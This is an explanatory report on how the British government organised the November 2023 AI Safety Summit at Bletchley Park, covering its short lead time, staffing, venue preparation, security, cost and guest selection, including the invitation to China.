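# Organizing the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in under five months

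## The June 2023 announcement and the team assembled to carry it out

The AI Safety Summit was an international meeting on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The British government held it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the Buckinghamshire estate where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Representatives of 28 governments attended, including the United States and China, along with company executives, researchers and civil society groups. On the first day, the UK government (2023) announced that the 28 countries and the European Union had agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on AI risk. Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister from October 2022 to July 2024, had announced the plan for the summit in June, less than five months earlier. The ministry responsible for AI, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology,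 was created in February 2023, according to its annual report (2024), so it was four months old at the announcement and about nine months old at the summit.

That department (DSIT) led the policy work and held the budget. Downing Street, or No 10, is the prime minister's office. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), the foreign ministry, runs Britain's embassies and has standing arrangements for staging large diplomatic events. The summit's subject was "frontier AI". Nappert-Rosales and Finlayson-Brown quote the government's definition in *The UK’s AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*. It covers general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and at least match the most advanced models of the day. In 2023 that meant systems like those behind ChatGPT and Google's Bard. A summit's lead time runs from the public announcement of the summit or its host to the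 opening day. Bletchley's was 147 days.

### What Sunak announced and what he left open

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, the day before talks with President Joe Biden at the White House. The UK government's press release that day, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, promised a meeting in the UK "this autumn". It gave no month, day or town, and described the guests only as "key countries, leading tech companies and researchers". Reporters noted the missing date at once, as in the Inquirer's *Britain to host first global summit on artificial intelligence safety* (2023).

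The intended result was also loosely defined. According to the bullet points at the top of the release, participants would agree safety measures to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks from AI. According to the text further down, they would only consider the risks, discuss how countries might reduce them together, and have a "platform" for working on a shared approach. An agreement would require a draft text and counterparts in other capitals with authority to negotiate it, while a discussion would need only a suitable venue and the right participants. In June the government had not publicly settled which of these it was organising.

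Sunak did have support from the industry. The government's press release included supportive statements from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and executives at Microsoft and the British firm Faculty. In May, Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and discussed AI with the other leaders of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies. The release included no statement from a foreign government. The first public commitment from one came a day later in the Biden administration's *Joint Statement—The Atlantic Declaration* (2023), in which the United States welcomed the plan and undertook "to attend at a high level", without promising that the president would come.

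Parliament learned little more over the summer. In a written question reprinted by Parallel Parliament as *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, a parliamentarian asked how many officials were working on the summit and when the draft agenda would appear. The minister gave neither a number nor a date, and replied that work was continuing on "the exact scope and outcomes".

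### The calendar

| Date (2023) | Step | Days before opening |
|---|---|---|
| 7 June | Sunak announces a summit for "this autumn" | 147 |
| 10 August | The government names Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black as the Prime Minister's Representatives | 83 |
| 24 August | The government announces the date and the venue | 69 |
| 4 September | The government publishes five objectives and opens formal talks | 58 |
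| 25 September | DSIT publishes an introduction to the summit | 37 |
| 31 October | DSIT's last update to that introduction; the list of confirmed attendees is out | 1 |
| 1 November | The summit opens | 0 |

The UK government publicly announced the summit's date and venue after more than half of the lead time, 78 of 147 days, had passed. Its announcement, *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*, promised details of the attendees "in due course" and referred to "the next three months" of talks and negotiations, although fewer than ten weeks remained.

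It gave no reason for choosing 1 and 2 November. Clifford came closest to explaining the choice on 8 November, when he told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in *Oral evidence* (2023) that the aim was to meet before companies released much more powerful models in 2024. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, he also said Sunak believed there was a limited window of time in which to act. This explains why the summit was held in 2023 rather than 2024, but not why it was held on those two days, since a meeting in mid-October or late November would have served the purpose just as well.

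### What an ordinary leaders' summit needs

Most leaders' summits rely on people and procedures that are in place before anyone announces a date. Each head of government has an envoy, known as a sherpa, who spends months negotiating with the other envoys so that most of the final text is ready before the leaders arrive. Invitations have to go out early because leaders' diaries fill up far ahead. Organizers also have to arrange police, accreditation, interpreters, hotel rooms for delegations and space for the press.

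Britain had done all this two years earlier, when it hosted the G7 at Carbis Bay in Cornwall. *Cornwall named as venue for G7 summit of world leaders* (Woodcock, 2021) reported the choice of venue on 16 January 2021, 146 days before the leaders met on 11 June. By this crude count, the Cornish organisers had one day less than the Bletchley organisers.

The count is misleading, though, because so much of the Cornish summit was in place before January. The G7 presidency rotates in a fixed order, so every member government had known for years that Britain would hold it in 2021. The membership was fixed and the sherpas were in post. The UK government's *G7 UK 2021* describes seven ministerial tracks that would run throughout the year, so the leaders did not have to negotiate everything at their own meeting. The January announcement was also more complete than Sunak's. The UK government's *UK to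 host G7 Summit in Cornwall* gave the exact days and the site, and named Australia, India and South Korea as invited guests. By the next day, local organisers could say that leaders would meet at Carbis Bay and that St Ives, Falmouth and other sites would take delegates and media, according to Devon and Cornwall Police's *Cornwall welcomes Government G7 leaders conference announcement* (2021).

The Bletchley organisers reached a comparable point on 24 August, still without a guest list, so the fairer comparison is 146 days for the G7 summit against 69 for Bletchley. Some late changes are normal even for a well-prepared summit. In the UK government's *The 2021 UK G7 Presidency Report*, the then prime minister thanked South Africa as a fourth guest, although it was not on the January list. But adding one guest to an established group is a much smaller job than choosing every guest from scratch.

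The G7 may be too strict a comparison. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, argues in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that calling the event a summit may have been a mistake. He says the word leads Europeans in particular to expect exhausted leaders haggling over a binding text until four in the morning, whereas Bletchley was "more a conference than a summit". Martin broadly admires the event and teaches at the school where Black held a fellowship, so his criticism is friendly. He has a fair point about what the meeting turned out to be, but the planners had chosen the word themselves, and they took on much of a summit's workload by seeking to bring in national leaders and negotiating a text with 28 governments.

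### The doubts of August

*UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), a briefing from the American law firm Akin dated 10 August, reported that the organisers had settled neither a date nor an invitation list, and that many people worried the summit would be delayed. It also listed what the firm's lawyers could not find out, including who in the British government was in charge, what concrete result it wanted, and how the agenda would fit with work that allies already had under way. The briefing already gave the month as November, although the government's own announcement that day promised only "autumn", with final dates "to be confirmed shortly".

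Officials from four countries also told Politico that they wanted Britain to hurry up, and other outlets repeated the report. One embassy official, quoted in City AM's *Sunak’s global AI safety summit plans ‘vague’ despite provisional autumn date*, called "early November" a "pretty vague" date and said that the embassy had heard little else. A senior European diplomat urged Britain to step up its planning so that the meeting could produce something of substance. In UKTN's *Bletchley Park to host UK’s AI safety summit in November* (2023), published on 17 August, a government spokesperson responded that preparations and discussions with international partners were "already in full flow". The venue had already leaked. The day before, SiliconANGLE's *UK AI summit plans progress, event now expected in the fall* (2023) had relayed a Bloomberg story about Bletchley Park, though the date was still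 unconfirmed.

These remarks come from a handful of anonymous officials, all in one piece of reporting, so they are weak evidence on their own. The government's later announcements partly support them. On 4 September the UK government said that Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, was that week launching "the start of formal engagement", and that Clifford and Black were beginning discussions with countries and some AI companies. There had no doubt been informal contacts in August, but an embassy official who felt badly informed in the middle of that month was probably right.

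The September announcement also gave the first worked-out account of what the summit was for. It set five objectives:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act
- a process for further international collaboration
- measures that individual organisations should take
- areas for joint research on safety
- a display of the good that safe AI could do

Akin's lawyers had asked about a concrete deliverable. None of the five objectives named a declaration or any other document for governments to sign.

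### Two envoys from outside

Ministers made the main staffing decision on 10 August, 83 days before the summit, when they named Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black as the Prime Minister's Representatives. The UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced* describes their task as "rallying leading AI nations, companies and experts". They were to work as sherpas for the summit, which had none yet.

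The two men had very different backgrounds, as the headline of Reuters' *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit* (2023) shows. Clifford was an investor who had co-founded Entrepreneur First, a firm that backs people before they have started a company. According to UKTN's *DSIT appoints Entrepreneur First chief to lead AI safety summit*, the firm had raised £130 million the year before. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds speculative research. The government described him as one of the only people from the private sector ever to take this kind of diplomatic post. Black, a diplomat, had been Britain's sherpa for both the G7 and the G20 and a deputy national security adviser. In the summer of 2023 he was on leave from the civil service with a fellowship at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government.

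The pairing made sense because Clifford knew the companies and the technology, Black knew how to get governments to agree on a text, and neither had time to learn the other's job. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the arrangement was unusual and that both envoys had been "hauled in from outside". A G7 host would normally already have its envoy in place, but Sunak's government took 64 days from the announcement to name its two.

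Clifford told ChinaTalk that a crash course in incentives and decision-making, inside the British system and especially outside it, would have helped him a good deal. He had arrived with a narrow question about what Britain wanted in AI and what it could trade for it. He then found that AI was only one part of a much broader relationship with each company and country. The large technology firms whose cooperation he needed were unhappy about the online safety bill, which was going through Parliament at the time. An experienced negotiator would have expected this. Presumably Black did, though only Clifford has described the work in such detail.

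### Who did what

Akin's question about who was in charge was never answered with a single name. Clifford and Black were the prime minister's representatives but worked from DSIT. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's AI adviser at Downing Street, led the country's AI strategy, including the Bletchley summit, according to his official biography, the UK government's *Henry De Zoete*. Donelan was the minister who opened formal engagement in September. That month the government told MPs that DSIT led the country's work on AI, according to UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023).

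Broadly, Downing Street supplied the initiative and the prime minister's authority, while the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) did the policy work and spent £27.7 million on the summit, according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. Emran Mian, DSIT's director general responsible for digital technologies, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the officials who set up the summit were also feeding into the G7's work on AI. They therefore had contacts in other governments to start from, but also a second international negotiation to handle at the same time. They were not a large group. In December 2023 Sarah Munby, the department's most senior official, told MPs that about 120 of its slightly more than 2,000 staff worked in teams devoted entirely to AI, according to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2023).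 The number had been growing fast, so there were probably fewer in August.

A separate unit, the Foundation Model Taskforce, provided the scientific research. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* describes a research team with an initial £100 million, which the government had modelled on the body that bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Hogarth, like Clifford, came from technology investing. He reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary, and the round-table discussions at Bletchley opened with his researchers' early findings.

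The FCDO contributed its embassies and its experience of running events. Interpreters from FCDO Services, an agency of the ministry, "mobilised quickly" for the summit, according to its *Our Annual Report and Accounts for 2023/24*. Other staff volunteered as liaison officers, each looking after a national delegation. The agency's head of sustainability, who was assigned to the Australians, marvelled in FCDO Services' *Scaling the summit* that colleagues had put together an event of that scale "in a few short months". She wrote that the volunteers had some guidance but learned a lot as they went along and shared tips to save time.

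With this many leaders, the work could easily have stalled. It may have kept moving partly because the most senior people kept paying attention to it. Mian told the committee that Sunak and Donelan had both given the summit "a massive amount of time". A prime minister who takes a personal interest can quickly settle a dispute that might otherwise occupy two ministries for a month.

### Ten weeks

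Clifford took a sabbatical from his firm for the job, according to the podcast London Futurists. He told ChinaTalk that he worked on the summit for only ten weeks, with a handover afterwards. He also told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November about "landing in the Department 10 weeks ago". Ten weeks before that hearing was 30 August, and ten weeks before the end of the summit was 24 August, though both start dates are approximate. He therefore began in earnest roughly two or three weeks after his appointment, at about the time the government announced the date and venue.

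For Clifford, the concentrated diplomatic effort took up less than half of the 147 days. He told the MPs that ten weeks of dealing with the rest of the world on AI had probably made the officials around him the best-qualified group of civil servants anywhere on the international side of AI, though he admitted saying so "with a tiny bit of bias". His last day was Friday 10 November. When a committee member asked whether somebody should now hold the envoy's role permanently, Mian replied that DSIT had not yet decided who would lead the work.

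## Why Bletchley Park was chosen and how the site was made ready

The government had a venue for the summit by the time Clifford began work in earnest. Bletchley Park is a Victorian country house on a 25-acre estate, 45 miles northwest of London. During the Second World War it housed the Government Code and Cypher School, the forerunner of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The mathematician Alan Turing led the team there that worked on Enigma, the machine German forces used to encipher their messages. According to the news agency AP, he built on the work of Polish codebreakers to develop the bombe, a machine that helped find the Enigma settings. Bletchley's codebreakers later used Colossus, one of the first programmable electronic computers, against the cipher Hitler used to communicate with his generals.

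Almost 10,000 people worked at Bletchley during the war, three-quarters of them women. They soon outgrew the mansion, so builders put up wooden huts and brick and concrete blocks around it. Local historians later stopped a plan to bulldoze the site for a supermarket, and it opened as a museum in 1994. An independent charity runs the museum, which had 197,881 visitors in 2023, not counting school parties, according to Bletchley Park Trust's *Annual Report and Accounts 2023*. Sunak's organisers were therefore borrowing a working museum, spread across the mansion and the wartime buildings.

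### The reasons ministers gave

In the announcement of 24 August, ministers gave only historical reasons for the choice. Sunak said that Britain had long been home to transformative technologies, so there was no better place for the summit. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, traced the origins of modern AI to Bletchley. Donelan was the most open about the effect she wanted, saying in the UK government's release that Bletchley Park "as the backdrop will reaffirm our historic leadership" in new technologies.

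Cleverly's claim is generous but defensible. Histories of AI more often start with a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College in the United States, but Turing was writing about machine intelligence before then, and the codebreakers Jack Good and Donald Michie later wrote about it at length. Chris Smith, a historian at Coventry University, told AP that wartime Bletchley was really "a massive civil service bureaucracy" that ran around the clock, although people imagine a few eccentric boffins winning the war with wool and wire.

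Milton Keynes City Council's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), published in September, is more telling. It answered questions from people who lived near the site, including why the summit was coming to Bletchley. These readers wanted to know about parking and road closures, so this was a natural place to mention any practical advantage, but the answer covered the codebreakers, Turing and Britain's tradition in technology, partly in the same words as the August press release. MKFM, a local radio station, attributed the government's list of questions and answers to DSIT in *What road closures will be in place*, so this was probably the department's own reply.

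### What commentators inferred

Journalists and academics suggested other motives. According to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), observers saw the summit as an attempt to regain influence after Brexit, to improve the image of an unpopular prime minister with an election due by January 2025, and to attract AI companies. Ciaran Martin, writing for the Blavatnik School of Government, was more favourable on the point about Brexit. He called it something of a coup for Sunak that other countries had let Britain take the lead, which few people would have predicted a few years earlier.

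These inferences may well be right, but they mostly explain why Sunak wanted to host a summit. A conference centre in London would have done as much for Britain's standing after Brexit. Only one of the inferences concerns the estate itself. ITPro Today's report also interpreted the venue as a symbol of Britain's place in the history of technology and its hopes for the future, and Donelan had said nearly the same thing in August.

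The symbolism did bring publicity, at least for the museum. The trust counted more than 5,500 web articles and nearly 200 print articles that mentioned Bletchley Park during the summit, and BBC Radio 4 broadcast its *Today* programme live from Turing's office in Hut 8. The agreed text also took its name from the place.

### Whether there was a practical reason

Neither Sunak nor his ministers named a venue they had rejected. They also did not say that Bletchley was convenient, easy to guard or free on the right dates, so any practical reasons given for the choice are inferred.

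Bletchley Park had several practical advantages. It is within an hour or so of London by train, with a station close by. One charity runs the museum and could close it to visitors. The charity had a reason to agree, because its visitor numbers were still below their pre-pandemic level and the organisers paid a hire fee that made up for the lost income. A new 250-seat auditorium was also due to open in September. The two sides seem to have agreed terms early. On 25 August, the day after the government's announcement, the Radio Society of Great Britain, which has a visitor centre on the estate, announced that the whole site would close from 28 October to 3 November (RSGB, 2023). The two sides must have negotiated those dates beforehand, probably by mid-August, when the venue's name reached the press.

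But the site was too small and stood among residential streets, and the organisers had to build much of the accommodation they needed. Helen Margetts, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute who attended the first day, wrote that the location made things difficult "for people without helicopters". Organisers who put convenience first would have hired a modern conference centre with halls and kitchens already in place. AP reported that the government had chosen the site for its symbolism, which is the most likely explanation. Bletchley's practical advantages probably made it feasible but were not the reason it was preferred.

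### Six weeks to build

IDENTITY, an events agency, turned the museum into a conference site. Its client was the FCDO, which already used it as its preferred agency for major events. According to IDENTITY's *AI Safety Summit*, the firm designed and built the full event infrastructure with "only six weeks’ notice". It also managed the delegates, designed the summit's visual identity and produced its digital content.

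According to its own publicity, IDENTITY started work six weeks before the opening, which would be 20 September, nearly four weeks after the government announced the venue. The agency has good reason to make its notice sound short, but the figure fits what other people saw at the site, and nobody has given a longer one. On this count, the builders had less than a third of the summit's lead time. IDENTITY does not explain what happened at the site in the four weeks before it started. Officials may have spent them on surveys and security plans, which an agency would need before it could design anything.

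The organisers also could not make full use of the six weeks, because the museum stayed open for most of them. The trust held its annual 1940s Weekend at the end of September, about ten days into the agency's work, and more than 3,000 people came. In its notice to residents, Milton Keynes City Council warned that visitors outside the closure dates would see temporary structures going up. The organisers did not have the estate to themselves until Saturday 28 October, which left them four full days before the first delegates arrived on Wednesday.

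Accounts differ on how many structures the workers put up. IDENTITY gives "four large-scale temporary structures", while the volunteer whose account appears in FCDO Services' article on the summit gives "over ten" at Bletchley Park itself. The agency may have counted only the big halls, while the volunteer also counted smaller units, such as those for catering, searches or the press. Other contractors may also have supplied some of them. This is a guess, since neither account includes a list, but it is more plausible than a mistake by one side. The volunteer also called the result the "Summit Village", which suggests many more than four structures.

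The agency also had to convert existing buildings to a standard fit for what it calls VVIPs, meaning heads of government and others who need the closest protection. In 2023 workmen cleaned and repaired the mansion's stone front, redecorated some rooms and resurfaced some of the roads. The trust says the summit's organisers paid for certain repairs, but its accounts do not separate these from the work it would have done anyway. On the opening day Bletchley Park (2023) announced that the mansion had benefited from "vital maintenance and conservation work" in preparation for the event.

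The museum's staff used the temporary halls as galleries, where they showed delegates an Enigma machine and fragments of the Colossus computers, most of which the authorities had destroyed after the war. Some exhibits were on loan from the National Archives, the British Library and King's College, Cambridge. Arranging this in a few weeks took considerable effort, even though the exhibits had no bearing on the negotiations. That effort fits the view that the venue was chosen for its history.

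The organisers used Stadium MK, Milton Keynes's football stadium, for accreditation and security checks, and the emergency services set up their hub at the MK Bowl, an open-air concert venue also in the city. Both places are built for crowds and vehicles, unlike Bletchley Park, a 25-acre heritage site. Moving the checks to the stadium presumably reduced the number of people and cars arriving at the park's gates.

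The work ran close to the deadline. Workers were still fitting out the interior when the FCDO Services volunteers came for a walkthrough before the summit. The account gives no date for this visit, and rooms are often unfinished a few days before an event. The volunteers therefore learned their way around a site that did not yet look as it would on the day. This helps explain why the liaison officers, who had to get delegations to the right room on time and set up their private meetings, relied on one another's tips.

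Storm Ciarán, a severe Atlantic storm, reached southern England during the summit. The volunteer looking after the Australians had to see to umbrellas as well, but she mentions no damage or delay. The organisers had still taken a risk by putting delegates in temporary buildings in November. An earlier start would not have removed that risk, because it came from choosing a small historic site and a late autumn date.

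### Closing the site and guarding it

The closure lasted longer than the organisers had planned. Public notices in August and September gave seven days, from 28 October to 3 November. The trust later recorded nine, and BBC News' *Bletchley Park security and flight restrictions begin* gave 6 November as the reopening date. The extra two days were the weekend after the summit, when contractors were probably still taking down what they had built. The National Museum of Computing, a separate museum on the same estate, also had to close. Its *Museum Closed* (2023) gave the closure as lasting until 7 November and attributed it to "circumstances outside our Museum’s control".

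Thames Valley Police ran the security operation, and few British forces have had more practice with such events. Its area includes Windsor Castle, where the monarch receives many state visitors. In the same financial year as the summit, the force dealt with the Coronation, Royal Ascot, the Reading Festival and visits by Presidents Biden and Zelenskyy, according to its *Chief Constable Statement of Accounts 2023/24* (2025). The organisers could rely on people who already knew the work, as the FCDO could with its preferred events agency.

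Police put fencing around the area and barriers across roads and footpaths. Fullbrook reported in *Bletchley mounted police and drones to patrol AI summit* that mounted officers, a drone unit and extra uniformed and plainclothes officers would patrol Bletchley and the wider city. From 26 October to 3 November the council limited parking and access on twelve nearby roads. It had listed the same twelve in September, so the police had probably settled the outline of the secure area by the end of that month. Some details were still unsettled in October, when MKFM told residents that access to roads might have to change "at relatively short notice".

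Planning for the airspace followed the same pattern. Ministers made the general order, the *Air Navigation (Restriction of Flying) (Bletchley Park) Regulations 2023* (UK Government, 2023), on 6 October, and it came into force two weeks later. A police sergeant told BBC News that such restrictions were typical for an event of this size. On 25 October the Department for Transport (2023) also restricted flying along a corridor from London to Bletchley and on to Stansted airport, for a visit by an unnamed guest of the government on 2 November. On 30 October, three days before the flight, the department changed the times and the area through the *Air Navigation (Restriction of Flying) (London, Bletchley and Stansted) (Amendment) Regulations 2023* (UK Government, 2023).

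Late changes to a visitor's journey are common at summits, and this one does not prove poor planning. Only some of the preparation could be done before the guest list was settled. Police could draw a perimeter in September, before they knew who would attend, but planning a protected flight had to wait until they knew who was flying and when.

### A rehearsal at three weeks' notice

Before a large event, the organisers, police and other emergency services usually rehearse together how they would respond to a crisis, such as an attack, a fire or an evacuation. For Bletchley, the FCDO bought this rehearsal from a consultancy, Controlled Events Limited, for £21,000. Contracts Finder (2024), the government's website for public contracts, lists it as a "Multi Agency Testing Exercise for the AI Safety Summit". The ministry awarded the contract on 10 October, and it began on 17 October, 15 days before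 the summit opened.

This was a direct award, meaning that the FCDO chose the supplier without a competition. The notice records a "Single Source Justification" but doesn't give the reason. Shortage of time is the most obvious explanation, since even a brief competition would have taken up much of those three weeks. But £21,000 is far below the value at which the law then required a full public tender, and the ministry might have gone straight to a firm it knew even with more time. The contract is therefore poor evidence that officials skipped normal spending checks.

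The date of the exercise matters more than its method, because the organisers needed time to correct any faults it exposed. If the consultants held it soon after 17 October, the organisers had up to two weeks to act on it, at a site where the halls were still going up. The contract ran until 17 November, more than two weeks after the summit, perhaps to allow for a written review. The notice does not give the day of the exercise or its results.

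### What the summit cost

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) spent £27.7 million on the two-day summit in the financial year 2023/24. Whoever requested that figure had asked only what "the department" spent, and DSIT gave no breakdown. The total comes to about £277,000 for each of the roughly 100 guests Clifford had said he expected, though it must also have paid for much that guests never saw. It is about twice the £13.5 million that the Bletchley Park Trust raised and spent over several years to restore three wartime buildings on the same estate.

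The public cost was probably higher than £27.7 million. The FCDO hired the events agency and bought the test exercise. The £27.7 million includes those bills only if DSIT reimbursed the FCDO, and DSIT's answer does not show whether it did.

Policing is the other likely gap. In *Thames Valley Police short-changed by government over state visits*, the Thames Valley Police and Crime Commissioner complains that the Home Office, the interior ministry, pays a force's additional costs for state visits, such as hired equipment, but not the officers' time. The commissioner was asking for more money and was writing about royal occasions at Windsor, so this doesn't show who paid at Bletchley. If the same rule applied there, the local force paid part of the bill, and that part appears in no department's total for the summit.

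According to Bletchley Park Trust's *Trustees' Report (Including Strategic Report)* (2025), the government helped to fund *The Age of AI*, an exhibition at the museum, as a legacy of the summit. It opened in February 2025 for two years. Any money spent on it after March 2024 is not included in the £27.7 million.

These gaps rule out a fair comparison with another summit. The G7 summit at Carbis Bay is the natural candidate, but it lasted three days, and a total that included the police would cover different things from one department's spending on Bletchley. A fair comparison would need the same items from both events, and DSIT has given only a single sum for Bletchley.

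It is also uncertain whether the haste raised the price. Suppliers can charge more when a customer has no time to look elsewhere, and building around a museum's opening hours in the last weeks before a deadline tends to mean overtime. But the FCDO already had an agency in place, and a shorter project means paying salaries for fewer months. Much of the expense must also have come from the choice of site, since the mansion was too small and the organisers would have needed the temporary halls even with a year's notice. Separating the effect of the haste from that of the site would require the agency's contract price and a quotation for the same work at normal notice. DSIT's answer includes neither, and the agency's account of the job omits the price.

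### Room for about a hundred

The size of the site affected who could come. In early October, Clifford wrote on X that the summit would have around 100 attendees, which meant "very tough decisions about invitations". UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported that he attributed the limit to the small venue and the wish for a tightly focused meeting. In UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), Viscount Camrose, a minister at DSIT, called the restrictions a "downside of Bletchley Park", but added that they had given the department "real focus and discipline" over both the guests and the agenda.

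Camrose was making the best of a constraint, but he may also have been right, since a hundred people can hold a discussion in a way that several thousand cannot. The size of the old buildings did not determine the number of guests, however. The new auditorium alone had 250 seats, and the organisers were adding large halls. But every minister or chief executive also brings staff and bodyguards, who take up room without counting as guests, and the broadcasters needed space too. The government had accepted this limit when it chose the estate, and it suited the kind of meeting Clifford wanted. It also gave him a polite reason to turn away the many start-ups and investors asking for a place.

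## Who was invited, and how late the guest list was settled

Clifford and the officials at DSIT had about eight weeks to fill those places. The only public rule for choosing guests appeared on 25 September in DSIT's introduction to the summit, which said the meeting would bring together "a small number of countries, academics, civil society representatives and companies" who had "already done thinking in this area". This rule could have justified almost any list, and it favoured people whom officials already knew. DSIT did not explain how it would judge whose thinking counted or how an organisation might ask for a place.

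Some invitations went out before the rule was public. By 7 September Britain had invited France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, six of the European Union's 27 member states, according to a count by the start-up publication Sifted that UKTN repeated. The government gave no reason for choosing these six. France, Germany and Italy belong to the G7. The others may have been invited because Spain held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council that autumn, the Netherlands had co-hosted a summit on military AI in February, and several large American technology firms have their European headquarters in Ireland. But all 27 members had a part in the EU's AI Act, a broad law then close to completion, so the other 21 had also considered how to regulate AI.

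Eight weeks later, DSIT's list of confirmed attendees had the same six EU members and no others, though Britain had had plenty of time to add a seventh. Unless other members quietly declined, Britain chose to invite only six, and a lack of time had little to do with it.

The EU's institutions took longer to decide. Coulter (2023) reported in *EU considering whether to attend Britain's AI summit, spokesperson says* on 22 September that Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, had a formal invitation but that the EU had not decided whether to attend. The organisers were keeping the invitation list secret, and some companies would not say whether they were on it. A month later, UKTN reported that Jourová still had not confirmed, but the Commission appeared on the final list.

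In early October, Clifford said he expected a rough split between cabinet ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society, according to UKTN. He would restrict companies to those "building the most powerful models". He denied that this was an attempt to "pull up the drawbridge", arguing that firms with potentially dangerous systems needed scrutiny.

The organisers did not keep to this restriction. The final list has 40 industry bodies, including some that were not building frontier models, such as the chip designers Arm and Graphcore, the cybersecurity firm Darktrace, the German defence company Helsing, the trade association techUK and the Omidyar Group, which manages a technology billionaire's investments and philanthropy.

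### A hundred places and about 150 people

Clifford had attributed the limit of about 100 partly to the venue. DSIT's introduction cited only the need for "a small and focused discussion", and directed everyone else to events before the summit.

The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) later gave a higher count, of "approximately 150 representatives" over the two days. Part of the gap may come from how officials counted. Day two had its own invitation list, so some people came only that day, and a limit on the number in the discussions at any one time would be lower than a total for both days.

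That can't explain all of it, though. Excluding the hosts, DSIT's list has 120 entries: 27 governments, 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 industry bodies and seven multilateral organisations. One person from each would have exceeded the limit, and some sent more than one. Australia, for example, sent its deputy prime minister and its science minister, according to FCDO Services.

The simplest explanation is that the organisers kept approving guests after they had reached their planned number. On 31 October, DSIT made its last update to the introduction, which still gave the figure of 100, and also updated the guest list, which had 120 entries. The limit kept the meeting far smaller than an ordinary technology conference, but the organisers found room for about 50 more people than they had planned, which weakens the limit as a reason for leaving out any particular group.

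### The invitation to China

The government had to defend its invitation to China in public. *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (Hughes, 2023) reported the invitation on 19 September, six weeks before the summit opened. The timing was awkward because Westminster was arguing over allegations that Chinese spies had infiltrated Parliament. In a statement quoted in VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*, Cleverly said that Britain could not keep its public safe "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech". The invitation had some cross-party support. Camrose told UKTN that he would find China's absence much more worrying than its presence, and the Labour frontbencher Darren Jones wrote that China "ought to be" there.

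China still had to accept the invitation. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he had done "a lot of work with the Chinese Government" during the preparations. About a month after the invitation became public, the Financial Times reported that China intended to send somebody, but UKTN noted on 23 October that it was unclear in what capacity. Members of Sunak's own party still wanted him to keep China away. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), published two days before the summit opened, describes a letter in which Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, urged him to reconsider.

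They managed this partly by dividing the second day. Sunak chaired one meeting, with leaders of friendly countries and heads of AI companies. Donelan chaired another at the same time, to which ministers from all 28 countries, including China, were invited. Aaron Bell, a Conservative on the committee, told Clifford that observers had assumed the Chinese were absent from that Thursday's meetings until the Chinese said their minister had been there. Clifford replied that China "participated fully" in the ministerial meeting.

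Clifford's account of how the plan developed is slightly muddled. He insisted that two tracks had always been planned and that nothing had changed. But he also said that the organisers decided early on to make day one broad and inclusive, with China present, and "then realised" that there was enough material for ministers to continue the next day. Both statements could be true if the meeting for friendly countries was planned from the start and officials added the ministerial one later. In that case, Britain for a time expected Chinese officials on day one only, which would explain why so many people thought that was the plan.

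The second track existed by 16 October, when DSIT's programme announced that Sunak would convene "a small group of governments, companies and experts" on day two while Donelan would "reconvene international counterparts". It was therefore not a last-minute response to a quarrel with Beijing. According to the UK government's summary of that day's round tables, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), Donelan's session covered disinformation in elections and the "State of the Science" report, an international review of the evidence on AI. China agreed to the report.

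Clifford said China was excluded from Sunak's meeting mainly because of "a jurisdictional issue". Sunak's group was discussing how governments would test companies' models before release. Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China, Clifford said, and Western ones did not serve customers inside it, so the tests had little to do with Beijing.

That reasoning applies to China but not to the other governments left out. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments at the meeting were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and Britain, along with the EU. Ministers from India, Brazil and Kenya were at Bletchley but not at that meeting, although American models had users in their countries. Australia and Singapore were included even though none of the companies at the meeting came from either country.

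Clifford's other description, countries with "aligned values and long-standing security co-operation", fits the selection better. All ten countries were also rich. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) notes that exclusive groups are often criticised as "a small club of rich countries making decisions for the rest of the world". Day one largely avoided that criticism by including governments from every inhabited continent, but it could be made of Sunak's meeting on day two. Holding the summit later would not have changed that, because the organisers had wanted a small group of allies from the start.

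### The nine companies of day two

The companies at Sunak's meeting also came from a separate list. Clifford told the committee that the organisers invited nine developers. Seven were what he called "the White House seven": Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration in July. The organisers added Elon Musk's xAI and Mistral, a young French company that Clifford considered an important voice for open-source models. *Safety Testing* has ten company names because it lists Google and Google DeepMind separately.

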